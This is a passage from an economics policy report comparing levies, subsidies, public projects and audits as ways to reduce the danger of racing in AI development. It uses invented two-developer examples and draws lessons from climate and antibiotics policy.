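The example with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe shows why private firms might respond. A firm that loses to an ordinary rival expects −90. If a public project has only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a firm that loses to it expects −15. That is better than the −20 the firm expects from winning, so some firms would rather let the public project win.

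With these numbers, a firm stops preferring to win only if the public project would have more than about a 93 percent chance of winning when the firm holds back. If the project has only an even chance against the other private firms, a firm that holds back expects −52.5. Winning is still better by 32.5, less than half the original difference of 70.

A weak public project would therefore reduce the pressure to race without ending it. A project strong enough to do more would be expensive. One of Anthropic's size would need about $18 billion a year for compute alone, and it would have to compete with every other developer for chips and researchers.

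The project must also stay cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that additional competitors normally make the race more dangerous, so a public project that hurried to keep up would make matters worse. This could well happen if a future government wants to announce that its project won the race. Private firms would slow down only if they believed the instruction to put safety first would last.

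A public project gives the government more direct control over how the money is spent than a subsidy does, and no private shareholder keeps the gain. But it takes years to build, while a developer that already has chips and researchers can start a funded safety project much sooner. A public project could also publish its safety methods, which would help private firms even if the project never came close to winning.

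### The cost of one dominant developer

Several of these results favour a market with one strong developer. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and especially poor when one has only a small lead. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist stops advancing the technology no later than two competing firms would.

A monopolist still stops later than is best for everyone else, because it ignores most of the harm to third parties. It also has the usual reasons to raise prices and less need to improve its products. Its customers would struggle to punish a broken safety promise because they would have no other supplier.

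Concentration can create its own dangers. Choi and colleagues note that if hospitals and banks depend on a small number of AI systems, a single bug could disrupt many of them at once. Suppose four equally large suppliers each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. All four fail together about once in 100 million years. If one supplier with the same chance of failure replaces them, everyone loses service about once in 100 years. The average number of customers affected each year is the same, but a hospital copes much better with a failure when it can send patients to a neighbour whose system still works.

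The race models leave out these costs, which can outweigh the gain in safety. Suppose a dominant developer would cost users and smaller firms $50 billion, and a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm to third parties. Favouring that developer is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than half a percentage point, before counting the cost of the subsidy. The 50 percent discount on all compute in the earlier example fails this test because it raises the chance of a disaster by one point. The discount on safety compute passes because it lowers that chance by 1.1 points, and it barely changes who wins, so it doesn't create a dominant developer.

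How long the market would stay concentrated is uncertain. Choi and colleagues describe several ways an early lead can grow: users supply data that improves the leader's model, its best internal models help build the next ones, and customers find it costly to switch. RAND, a US research organisation, warns against both overreacting to brief leads and underestimating the conditions that make leads last. The government would have to keep paying to preserve a lead that fades quickly, but it may be unable to reverse one that reinforces itself, even after learning that it picked the wrong company.

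In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose two criteria that bear on this choice. A policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone could easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A levy on one developer's rivals does badly on the second criterion, because whoever decides which company is exempt can let that company dominate the market. It may also fail the first if the government chooses the exempt company for political reasons or misjudges which developer is cautious.

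A safety subsidy that any developer can claim on the same terms meets both criteria more easily. Large developers would still receive most of the money if payments were based on spending, so a government worried about concentration could cap the amount each one receives.

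## Which instrument adds more to welfare in a worked case with two developers?

This example uses invented numbers, all in the same unit of money, to compare a levy with a subsidy. Two developers, A and B, do capability research, and A also does safety research.

### Charging both developers

If A does x_A units of capability work and B does x_B, A's profit is

15x_A − x_A²/2 − 0.5·x_A·x_B

The first term is the revenue from the work, the second is its rising cost, and the third is the business that A loses to B. B's profit has the same form. Each unit of work by either developer also causes 5 of harm to third parties.

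Another unit of work adds 15 − x_A − 0.5x_B to A's profit, so A expands until this gain is zero. B does the same. Each does 10 units and earns 50, and together they cause 100 of harm, so welfare is zero. If X is the total amount of work, welfare is 10X − X²/2. It peaks at 50 when X is 10, half the 20 units the developers choose.

A uniform levy of 7.5 per unit brings the developers' total down to 10 units. When each developer does 5 units, another unit harms third parties by 5 and the rival by 2.5, and the levy equals the sum of these harms. A levy of 5, which covers only the harm to third parties, would still achieve most of the gain, because the developers would do 13.3 units in total and welfare would be 44.4.

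| | No policy | Levy of 7.5 on both | Levy of 7.5 on B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's capability work | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B's capability work | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A's profit | 50 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| B's profit | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Levy revenue | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Harm to third parties | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Welfare | 0 | 50 | 37.5 |

### Charging only B

For every unit of work B cuts because of the levy, A adds half a unit, because it has less competition. A levy of 7.5 drives B out completely. A then does 15 units, and raising the levy further changes nothing, so no levy on B alone can bring the total below 15.

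Welfare is still 37.5 higher than with no policy, but the government collects nothing and A's profit more than doubles. The uniform levy raises 75, which is worth another 22.5 if it replaces other taxes and the cost of public funds is 30 cents per dollar. The example also leaves out what users lose when only one supplier remains.

### Subsidising A's safety research

Suppose developer A pays s²/2 for s units of safety research. Each unit is worth 2 to A, 5 to the public, and 1 to developer B, which can copy some of the research. A stops at 2 units, where the marginal cost equals A's own benefit per unit. Total welfare is highest at 8 units, where the marginal cost equals the combined benefit per unit to A, B and the public.

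If the government pays 75 percent of the cost of A's safety research, A chooses 8 units. The subsidy costs taxpayers 24. A and B each gain 6 and the public gains 30, so welfare rises by 18 after subtracting the subsidy. If each public dollar costs society an extra 30 cents, the gain falls to 10.8.

A slightly smaller subsidy would then be better. If the government pays 69 percent of the cost, A does about 6.4 units of research. This subsidy costs taxpayers only 14 and adds about 12.5 to welfare. A higher rate would add research worth little more than it costs, and would also pay A more for all the earlier units.

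### When the levy and the subsidy tie

With these numbers, the uniform levy adds 50 to welfare and the subsidy adds 18, before the cost of public funds. The levy adds more because capability work affects others more strongly than safety research does. Without any policy, another unit of capability work harms third parties by 5 and the rival by 5, for a total of 10, while another unit of safety research benefits others by 6. In this example, the gain from correcting either problem is half the square of the total effect on others.

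If each unit of capability work caused harm of only 1 instead of 5, another unit would leave others 6 worse off, and the two policies would each add 18 to welfare. They would each add 50 if the harm stayed at 5 but each unit of safety research were worth 9 to the public.

| Harm per unit | Best uniform levy | Gain from that levy | Gain from a levy of 7.5 on B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
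| 1 | 4.5 | 18 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 32 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 11.25 | 112.5 | 62.5 |

When harm is small or zero, removing B does almost as well as charging both developers. This is a reason to be cautious about the example, because at zero harm the gain of 12.5 is what the developers could achieve by forming a cartel and doing less work. The calculation counts that gain as an improvement because it leaves out the users.

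The table also applies when users benefit from capability work. If each unit gives them a benefit of 4 beyond what they pay, a harm of 5 has the same effect on welfare as a harm of 1, and the levy and the subsidy tie. If users gain 10 per unit, the best levy is zero, because their benefit offsets both the harm and the business stealing. If they gain more than that, the government should encourage capability work. Martin Herran and Rubio describe the same conflict in a polluting industry with few firms. Market power makes the firms produce too little, while pollution that they don't pay for makes them produce too much, and the right policy depends on which problem is larger.

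This is the main reason to doubt that the levy's lead in the example carries over to real AI developers. Someone who thinks third-party harm far exceeds the benefit to users will favour the levy, while someone who thinks the two are close will see little to gain from it and may well prefer the subsidy, even after counting the cost of public funds.

### Using both

The levy leaves A's safety research at 2 units, and the subsidy leaves total capability work at 20. Using both adds 68 to welfare, more than either could add alone. The levy also raises enough money to pay for the subsidy three times over, though the government could otherwise use that money to reduce other taxes.

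The example treats the two problems as separate, but successful safety research may also make each unit of capability work less harmful. Suppose research reduces the harm per unit from 5 to 4. Without a levy, this reduction is worth 20, because the developers do 20 units. With the best levy, it is worth only 10.5, because they do about half as much. A government with a levy therefore has somewhat less reason to subsidise this kind of research, and it should lower the levy if the research succeeds.

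Work in environmental economics also supports using both instruments. *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* (Fullerton and Mohr, 2002) examines three published models in which a government can't measure the damage directly and so subsidises a cleaner alternative. In each model, adding a tax on the product raises welfare.

In one of the models, firms either pay $30 a barrel to dispose of toxic waste legally or dump it illegally and risk a $765 fine. In the model, a 50 percent subsidy for legal disposal cuts the number of firms that dump illegally from about 1,400 to about 310. But the subsidy also makes waste cheaper, so every firm that already used legal disposal produces twice as much of it. Adding a tax on the firms' products reduces that extra waste and makes the welfare gain about three times as large as with the subsidy alone.

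A subsidy for AI safety could have the same side effect if it made advanced systems cheaper to build. Fullerton and Mohr point out that governments can tax a sale more easily than damage, because the buyer also has a record of the sale. Purchases of chips and AI services both leave such records, but taxing only the services could shift chips towards research.

### Rewards and punishments in an AI race

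*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards for careful developers with punishments for careless ones. In each round of the race it models, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A careless winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

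If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

- **Below 33 percent**, developers skip precautions, and they earn more on average than if all of them were careful.
- **Between 33 and 78 percent**, they still skip precautions, although all of them would earn more if everyone were careful.
- **Above 78 percent**, they choose to be careful.

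The upper limit is so high because a developer gains a lot by being careless when its rival is careful. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against another careless one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives 1.5 times as fast, so being careful is the better choice only if the risk leaves the careless developer with less than 1/4.5, or 22 percent, of what it would otherwise expect.

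In the model, careful developers hand out the punishments and rewards themselves. A careful developer can slow down a careless one, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows down the developer that takes it.

In the middle range, punishment usually reduces carelessness at least as much as rewards do. It can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target, since a careless developer that has come to a halt can't win. A reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. For example, if a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to give another 3, rewarding becomes the stronger strategy against carelessness once the risk is above 44 percent. But careful developers that accept rewards without giving any do better still, so few developers keep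 giving them. Rewards reduce carelessness most when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more.

The advantage reverses when the risk is low. Effective punishment then stops developers from taking risks that were worth taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this effect in their model. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishments may work better when it is clearly high.

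That advice depends on who is harmed in a disaster. In the model, only the careless developer loses anything, so the low-risk range is where carelessness benefits developers. If the model also included harm to third parties worth nine times the prize, the upper end of that range would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent. Much of what looked like over-regulation would then be sensible caution, and uncertainty about the risk would be a weaker reason to prefer rewards.

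Over-regulation is still possible in principle. Suppose that capability work in the two-developer example does no harm and gives users a benefit of 2 per unit beyond what they pay. The uniform levy of 7.5 would then reduce welfare from 140 to 120.

The model's punishment is closer to a penalty for unsafe conduct than to a levy on computing power, which careful developers would also pay. Later work by Han and others, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), narrows the penalty to unsafe behaviour where there is a voluntary commitment. According to the paper, this greatly reduces such behaviour in the middle range and avoids over-regulation when the risk is low. The White House Accord includes voluntary commitments but no penalties.

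### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one AI provider and several client firms, and compares policies that all affect safety training. Fines make accidents more expensive, and subsidies make training cheaper. By its formulas, doubling the cost of an accident and halving the cost of training have the same effect on how much training a client firm's model gets.

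The next table shows a client firm that spends 10 on training and loses 10 to accidents before any policy. It leaves out the provider's training and assumes that doubling training halves accident losses.

| | No policy | Fines double the cost of an accident | Government pays half of training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Firm's total cost | 20 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
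| Effect on the public budget | 0 | +7.1 | −7.1 |

The two policies lead to the same amount of training at the same combined cost to the firm and the government, 21.2, but they differ in who pays. The fines are better given the cost of public funds, while the subsidy is better for the firm's profit and so for the adoption of AI. Whether slower adoption is a loss depends again on how the benefit to users compares with the harm to others.

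A minimum safety standard changes nothing if it is below what firms already do. A stricter standard raises the safety of their products, but if it is too strict, firms may stop using the AI model. In an earlier model by Laufer and others, weak regulation could make AI less safe, but this does not happen in Tsoy's model.

An audit can also require the provider to do more training. If the client firms respond by doing less training themselves, the products are no safer, but a moderate requirement still spares the clients duplicate work. Tsoy suggests that the government could also subsidise the provider's training and recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies involved.

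Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly and need little public money. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model private regulators that a government pays to check AI companies. If the government pays only for each unsafe company they catch, a regulator good enough to deter everyone earns nothing, so regulators have little reason to invest in better tests. In the model, regulators have better incentives if the government always pays them unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Good audits may therefore need a steady public budget, which reduces their cost advantage over subsidies.

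### When a subsidy attracts new developers

A fine and a subsidy can have the same effect on existing firms and still lead to different numbers of firms. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates drew attention to this problem in pollution policy. Their chapter *Taxes versus subsidies* (2012, reissued online from the 1988 second edition of their book *The Theory of Environmental Policy*) compares polluters that ask for public money with a robber who wants his victims to pay for him to give up crime. They accept that some polluters have a fair claim to help, but even a fair subsidy can make pollution worse.

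Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains how this happens when the government pays firms for every unit of pollution they avoid:

1. Each firm produces less, because every unit it makes now costs it some subsidy.
2. The payments make the business more profitable, so new firms enter.
3. Competition pushes the price down, and customers buy more than before.

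Ten firms that each emitted 10 tons might become fourteen firms that each emit 8, which would raise total emissions from 100 tons to 112. A tax on pollution reduces each firm's emissions in the same way but makes the industry less attractive to new firms.

The result doesn't always hold. In simulations Kohn describes, total emissions can fall if firms pollute less per unit when they produce less, or if new firms drive up the pay of scarce managers. Kohn adds that cleaner technology can have the same effect. In AI, new developers would compete for scarce researchers and chips, which should also limit entry.

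In the two-developer example, a subsidy could lower welfare by attracting a third developer. A newcomer just like A and B would earn 28 from capability work and 2 from safety research, not counting the benefit of what it learns from the others. If entry costs 32, it stays out. A 75 percent subsidy open to all developers raises its profit from safety research to 8, so it enters. Total capability work rises from 20 to 22.5, and welfare falls by 28, in addition to the 32 spent on entry. The newcomer's safety research would have to be worth more than 60 after costs to offset these losses, whereas A's subsidised research is worth 32.

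With the uniform levy in place, the newcomer would earn only 7 from capability work and would stay out even if it could get the subsidy. This is another reason to use both the levy and the subsidy.

Entry by new developers is probably a minor problem for the most advanced AI. Safety research is a small part of what a developer spends, perhaps 4 percent of the compute bill at Anthropic, so even a generous subsidy would cover little of the cost of becoming a rival. Entry is a bigger problem if the government defines safety research loosely, because a newcomer could then use the subsidy to pay for much of its ordinary work.

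### Why a favoured developer would lobby for charges on its rivals

In the example, the levy on B alone raises A's profit by 62.5 and costs B 50. A would therefore spend more to get the levy than B would to prevent it. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats this kind of regulation as a contest in which companies bid for the rules they want.

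The levy on B alone adds 37.5 to welfare. If A and B together spend more than that on lawyers, consultants and advertising to influence the decision, society would be worse off than with no policy.

Lobbying is an even greater threat once a uniform levy exists. Exempting A would then raise its profit from 12.5 to 112.5, while B has only 12.5 left to lose. Most of the loss would fall on taxpayers, who would lose 75 in revenue, and on third parties, who would suffer 25 more harm. Both groups are likely to follow a tax bill less closely than A does.

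A levy of 3 on B would raise A's profit from 50 to 72 even though B would stay in the market with 6 units of work. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrast this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company hurts its rivals by lowering their revenue. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, summarise the argument that making rivals' production more expensive is more credible than predatory pricing because it pays off immediately, even if the rivals stay. One early example was a US mining case about negotiating higher wages, which raised competitors' costs.

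The rule can even be the same for everyone. Suppose a safety standard costs B 60 to meet but costs A only 20, because A already has most of the staff and procedures. B would lose money and leave the market, and A's profit would rise from 50 to 92.5. *Enemy of my enemy* applies similar reasoning to climate policy. In its model, two firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker before they compete, and one may adapt to regulation more easily than the other.

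There is evidence that companies behave this way. Researchers writing in ProMarket examined more than 20,000 lobbying reports by US companies and found that larger firms were significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules that impose fixed costs. One of their examples is a 2009 tobacco law, whose testing and reporting requirements Philip Morris could afford much more easily than the makers of discount cigarettes could.

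The evidence for AI is less systematic. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that safety standards and limits on computing power could keep newcomers out, and notes that the heads of Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology companies promoting standards that match their internal practices and that rivals with fewer resources would struggle to meet. Major AI companies sharply increased their lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, although much of that money may have been spent opposing regulation.

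A company's commercial interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad or that the company is insincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. In the two-developer example, the levy on B alone makes A much richer and is still better than having no policy. The government should judge it by comparing it with the uniform levy, which A has strong reason to oppose.

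The subsidy faces much less resistance from the industry because A and B each gain 6 from it. Both developers would fight the uniform levy, which adds the most to welfare in this example, because each loses 37.5 under it.

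## What has the same comparison shown in climate and antibiotics policy?

Economists have compared levies with research subsidies for much longer in climate policy than in AI. Both fields have much the same two market failures. A power station that burns coal harms people who don't buy its electricity, and a company that improves a wind turbine gives its competitors ideas they didn't pay for. A carbon tax addresses the first problem and a research subsidy addresses the second.

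One serious proposal in antibiotics policy comes close to a levy on competitors. It would charge companies that do no research and use the money to reward those whose research succeeds.

### Six ways to cut the same emissions

*Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares six policies for US electricity. In its model, producers of renewable energy do research and gain experience for five years, then benefit from lower costs for 20 years. They capture only half the value of what they learn.

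Each policy is just strong enough to cut emissions by 4.8 percent, which is what a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide achieves. The costs in the table exclude the climate benefit, which is about the same for all six policies.

| Policy | Ways to cut emissions that it doesn't encourage | Cost per year | Cost relative to an emissions price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on emissions | None | $0.24 billion | 1.0 |
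| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | Using less electricity | $0.33 billion | 1.4 |
| Tax on all electricity from fossil fuels | Switching from coal to gas | $0.38 billion | 1.6 |
| Minimum share for renewables | Using less electricity; switching from coal to gas | $0.48 billion | 2.0 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | Using less electricity; switching from coal to gas | $0.58 billion | 2.5 |
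| Subsidy for renewable research | Using less electricity; switching from coal to gas; cutting emissions early | $2.9 billion | 12.5 |

The research subsidy costs so much because it works only by making renewables cheaper, and only after the research succeeds. To reach the target, the government must pay 88 percent of the cost of research, and research must grow to more than forty times its normal level. Emissions fall by only 0.4 percent in the first stage, while power companies pass up cheap opportunities to burn less coal.

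A smaller research subsidy is good policy, though. If the government pays 50 percent of the cost, which makes up for the half of the value that producers don't capture, the economy gains $0.20 billion a year before counting any benefit to the climate. But emissions fall by only 1.4 percent. Raising the subsidy to 88 percent to meet the whole target is expensive because much of the extra research is worth less than it costs.

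A combination of policies does best. With the 50 percent research subsidy and a small subsidy for early renewable electricity, an emissions price of $4.50 is enough to reach the target. The combination produces a gain of $0.04 billion a year, compared with a cost of $0.24 billion for the emissions price alone. Most of the cut in emissions still comes from the price.

The ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. The research subsidy costs 3.5 times as much as the emissions price if producers capture only a quarter of the value of what they learn, and 44 times as much if research does less to reduce costs. The subsidy is the most expensive policy in every test. But Fischer and Newell study a modest cut in emissions and gradual improvements in technology, and they think research could matter more for deep cuts that need a breakthrough.

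In AI, too, a subsidy for safety research can be worth its cost and still be a poor substitute for a levy on speed, because it gives developers no reason to reduce danger in ways that need no new research, such as waiting longer before training the next model.

### Why a carbon tax alone costs more

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models what leads scientists to work on clean or dirty technology. In the model, dirty technology starts out more advanced and has the larger market, so improving it is more profitable, and each improvement widens its lead. Without any policy, all scientists therefore keep working on dirty technology until the environment collapses.

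The best policy in the model includes a carbon tax to reduce pollution from today's production and a subsidy to move scientists into clean research. A government that uses only the tax must also make clean research profitable with it, which usually requires a higher tax than the pollution alone would justify. In one example, the tax has to start 40 times higher than it would with the subsidy. The higher tax reduces production and consumption more in the early years, before clean technology has caught up. In the paper's four examples, relying on the tax alone is as bad as losing between 1 and about 3 percent of consumption in every period.

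The subsidy can be temporary, because scientists work on clean technology without support once it is far enough ahead. How quickly clean energy takes over depends on how easily it can replace dirty energy. If buyers use about 10 percent less dirty energy relative to clean energy when its relative price rises by 1 percent, clean energy supplies 90 percent of the total within 30 years. If they use only about 3 percent less, this takes more than 100 years, even when all research switches to clean technology immediately.

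Delay can be harmful because dirty technology gets further ahead in the meantime. In one example, waiting ten years is as bad as losing 8.5 percent of consumption. The equivalent loss is only 0.04 percent in another, where clean energy is a weaker substitute and the government gives less weight to the future.

A tax on profits from dirty technology can also move scientists into clean research. The model has a fixed number of scientists, who choose between the two fields by comparing profits, so lowering dirty profits has the same effect on their choice as raising clean ones. This resembles the choice between supporting one AI developer and charging its rivals, although the two options affect the public budget differently.

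Acemoglu and colleagues give research subsidies a larger role than Fischer and Newell do, partly because their examples run for centuries instead of 25 years, which gives research time to change the whole energy system. AI developers may have much less time. If takeoff lasted 18 months, as in Gan's baseline, a subsidy that takes five years to produce results would be too late unless the government started paying well before takeoff began.

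### Later evidence on climate research

Later studies support the assumption that energy prices affect what companies invent. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Philippe Aghion and others, examines patents from car companies across 80 countries. Companies that face higher fuel prices, including tax, tend to patent more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. They also tend to keep working on the kinds of technology they already know. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), reviews this literature and describes ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices.

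Economists disagree more about how much a research subsidy adds. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, patents last for only one period, which is five years in their examples, so inventors soon lose the profit from their work. The economists Greaker and Heggedal argue that research subsidies are less effective than carbon taxes when patents last longer, according to *Induced Effect of Environmental Regulation on Green Innovation*. Acemoglu and colleagues address this kind of concern in their paper, noting that even a permanent patent doesn't pay an inventor for later inventions that build on the first. There is therefore still a case for a subsidy when patents last longer, though for a smaller one.

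Scientists also can't always change fields easily. If the model includes even a small cost of switching, a disaster becomes more likely and the carbon tax has to be higher. The supply of researchers could similarly limit what a subsidy for AI safety achieves. If few capability researchers are able or willing to do safety research, the money may mostly raise the pay of people who already do it.

### Where AI differs from climate

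A government can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, but no comparable measure exists for the danger of an AI system. A levy on all computing power is therefore closer to the tax on all electricity from fossil fuels than to a price on emissions. That tax costs 61 percent more than an emissions price for the same cut because it treats coal and gas alike. Computing power is probably an even worse measure of harm than fossil-fuel electricity, because all fossil fuels release carbon, whereas developers use some of their chips for safety research, which reduces danger.

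The effect on innovation could also differ. Expensive fuel makes drivers want cars that use less of it, which gives car companies a reason to invent them. Expensive computing power would likewise give AI developers a reason to invent methods that need fewer chips, but those methods would let them do more capability research with the chips they have, which could offset part of the slowdown from the levy. A levy would encourage safety research as fuel taxes encourage clean cars only if it were lower for safer systems.

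Another difference is that clean energy replaces dirty energy, while safety research is done alongside capability research. A solar farm can make a coal plant unnecessary, but a developer that uses an alignment method to make a powerful model safer still builds the model.

Acemoglu and colleagues briefly consider a version of their model that is closer to the case of AI, in which scientists can either make machines more productive or make existing machines pollute less. A research subsidy can still prevent a disaster, but it has to be permanent, and it slows long-run growth because it takes scientists away from improving productivity. The best policy still includes a carbon tax.

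The case for a temporary subsidy therefore probably doesn't apply to most AI safety research. A government should expect to keep paying as long as new AI systems bring new dangers. One exception would be a method of building AI that was much safer than current methods and just as useful. Developers might eventually prefer it without a subsidy, as scientists come to prefer clean technology in the main version of the model.

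Neither climate model includes a race for a large prize. The power companies in Fischer and Newell's model are too small to affect prices, so a carbon tax needs to cover only the harm from emissions. But in Gan's baseline, about 94 percent of the levy offsets what developers can take from one another. Experience with setting carbon taxes is little help in estimating that part of the levy.

### Pay or play

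Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic as people use it, so doctors should save a new one for infections that older drugs can't treat, which can keep its sales low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an antibiotic costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $500 million, but is worth $5 billion to society because it is available when nothing else works. No company would develop it for profit. In the AMR Industry Alliance's *AMR Industry Declaration*, drug companies acknowledge that the value assigned to antibiotics often doesn't reflect their benefit to society, and they ask governments for funding.

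In 2016, a review for the British government led by the economist Jim O'Neill proposed giving a company $1 billion when it launched a new antibiotic, according to *We need to radically overhaul antibiotic R&D, says superbug review* on the news site Science|Business. In return, the company would have to make sure that the drug was available when needed but not overused. The reward would let the company recover its costs without having to sell as much of the drug as possible.

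O'Neill suggested funding the rewards by charging companies that did no antibiotic research 0.25 percent of their annual sales, while companies that did such research would be exempt or get their money back, according to ThinkAdvisor's *To avert post-antibiotic armageddon, pharma must pay or play* (2016). The Review on Antimicrobial Resistance (2016) listed this as one of five ways to raise money, along with national health budgets, money from international institutions, a tax on antibiotics, and transferable vouchers as rewards for new drugs. The review put the cost of all its proposals at up to $40 billion over ten years and the cost of drug resistance at as much as $100 trillion by 2050.

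The levy's effect depends heavily on how the exemption is designed. A company with sales of $40 billion would owe $100 million a year. If any antibiotic research earned a full exemption, a token $5 million project would save the company $95 million. pharmaphorum's *The superbug battle* describes a better version, in which companies deduct what they spend on useful research from what they owe. The company would then still owe $95 million after its $5 million project. Research would cost it nothing extra up to $100 million, but the levy would give it no reason to spend more than that.

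The levy might also raise too little money. One $1 billion reward would use up a year's payments from companies with combined sales of $400 billion. If every company did research instead of paying, the fund would be empty just when there might be more new drugs to reward.

### The industry's objection and what followed

Three trade associations opposed the levy on the day the review appeared. They welcomed rewards for new antibiotics but objected to "punitive payments", as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government review says antibiotics should not be prescribed without rapid diagnostic test* reported. They said taxing only one part of the life sciences sector would damage goodwill, cooperation and the industry's voluntary investment.

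The complaint about fairness has some merit. A company that sells only cancer drugs doesn't cause antibiotic resistance, so a charge of 0.25 percent of its sales isn't tied to any harm it does. Of the review's five options, the tax on antibiotics comes closest to a corrective levy, because using antibiotics makes bacteria resistant. According to Lincoln Daily News, the argument for charging the whole industry was that resistance is a systemic risk to the industry. Many cancer patients, for example, need antibiotics during treatment because chemotherapy weakens their immune systems.

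The warning about voluntary investment is less convincing. If companies could deduct what they spend on research from the levy, those that already did enough would pay nothing, and the levy would fall mainly on companies that had little voluntary investment to withdraw.

The industry's next step came in September 2016, when 13 large drug companies signed a "Roadmap for Progress", according to the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance's *Industry declaration* page. They made voluntary commitments on pollution from antibiotic factories, responsible use, affordable access, and more open collaboration in discovering new drugs.

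In 2019, O'Neill was still arguing for "pay or play" and accused the industry of talking without acting. Reuters' *Big Pharma accused of 'endless talk, no action' on antibiotic threat* (2019) reports that an international trade association called some of his ideas "pipe dreams" and asked for incentives with broader support.

England later adopted a similar reward but funded it through taxes instead of a levy. In 2022, the National Health Service began paying a fixed yearly fee for each of two antibiotics, however many patients needed them. This separates a company's income from its sales, as O'Neill wanted.

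### A similar levy for AI developers

Under a pay-or-play levy, each AI developer would pay a charge on its sales, minus what it spent on safety research. Any developer could avoid the charge by spending enough on safety research, so the government would not have to choose a favoured developer, as it would with a levy only on rivals. Developers would still have a reason to relabel other work as safety research or lobby for a broad definition of it.

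The levy rate would have to be much higher than O'Neill's. Based on the first half of 2026, Anthropic seems to use roughly $780 million of computing power a year for safety research. A levy of 0.25 percent would exceed that only if its annual sales were above $312 billion. At lower sales, Anthropic would owe nothing and have no new reason to do safety research. A levy of 5 percent would give a developer with sales of $50 billion a reason to spend up to $2.5 billion on it.

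The industry's complaint about fairness is weaker for AI. A maker of cancer drugs doesn't contribute to the problem that the levy would pay to solve, but a developer that races while neglecting safety adds to the danger. A levy on that developer can therefore be justified even if the revenue doesn't fund research. The levy would also affect competition more. A cancer drug and an antibiotic rarely compete for the same patients, whereas AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so a levy on those that do little safety research would help those that do more. This could make safety research more attractive, but in the race models it could also encourage the developers that gain from the levy to go faster.

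Rewards for success would be harder to copy in AI safety. Regulators can test in clinical trials whether an antibiotic cures infections, and a company gets the reward only if its drug passes. A safety method may work on today's models but fail on more capable ones, which researchers can't yet test.

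## How can public money be tied to safety achieved?

Governments usually pay part of the cost of research, whether or not it succeeds. A developer that receives such support can spend heavily on safety research and still release a dangerous system. A government could instead pay only for safety achieved, but then someone has to measure how safe a system is, which most existing schemes avoid by paying for the work.

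### Tax relief and grants today

The US tax system already pays for part of AI developers' research, but it treats capability research and safety research alike. The Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress writes that the 2025 tax law shifted after-tax returns towards research, investment and start-ups in general. If tax relief is worth 10 cents per dollar of research spending, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, 6 percent of it on safety, would get $940 million for capability research and $60 million for safety research.

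Britain funds alignment research through grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Each project could receive £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund can also provide computing power. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government expected a second round in summer 2026, but the Institute now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

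An AI developer could in principle apply to the fund, since some of the funders accept applications from for-profit companies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). But a company that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three fiscal years. Anthropic seems to use about £315,000 worth of computing power for safety research every five hours. The largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, therefore help to pay for other people's research instead of receiving grants.

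The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and may ask for a partial refund if they don't finish. This ties the money to completed work. Researchers still get paid for a careful experiment that finds a safety method doesn't work, as they should, because others can then stop trying that method.

### What companies do with research tax credits

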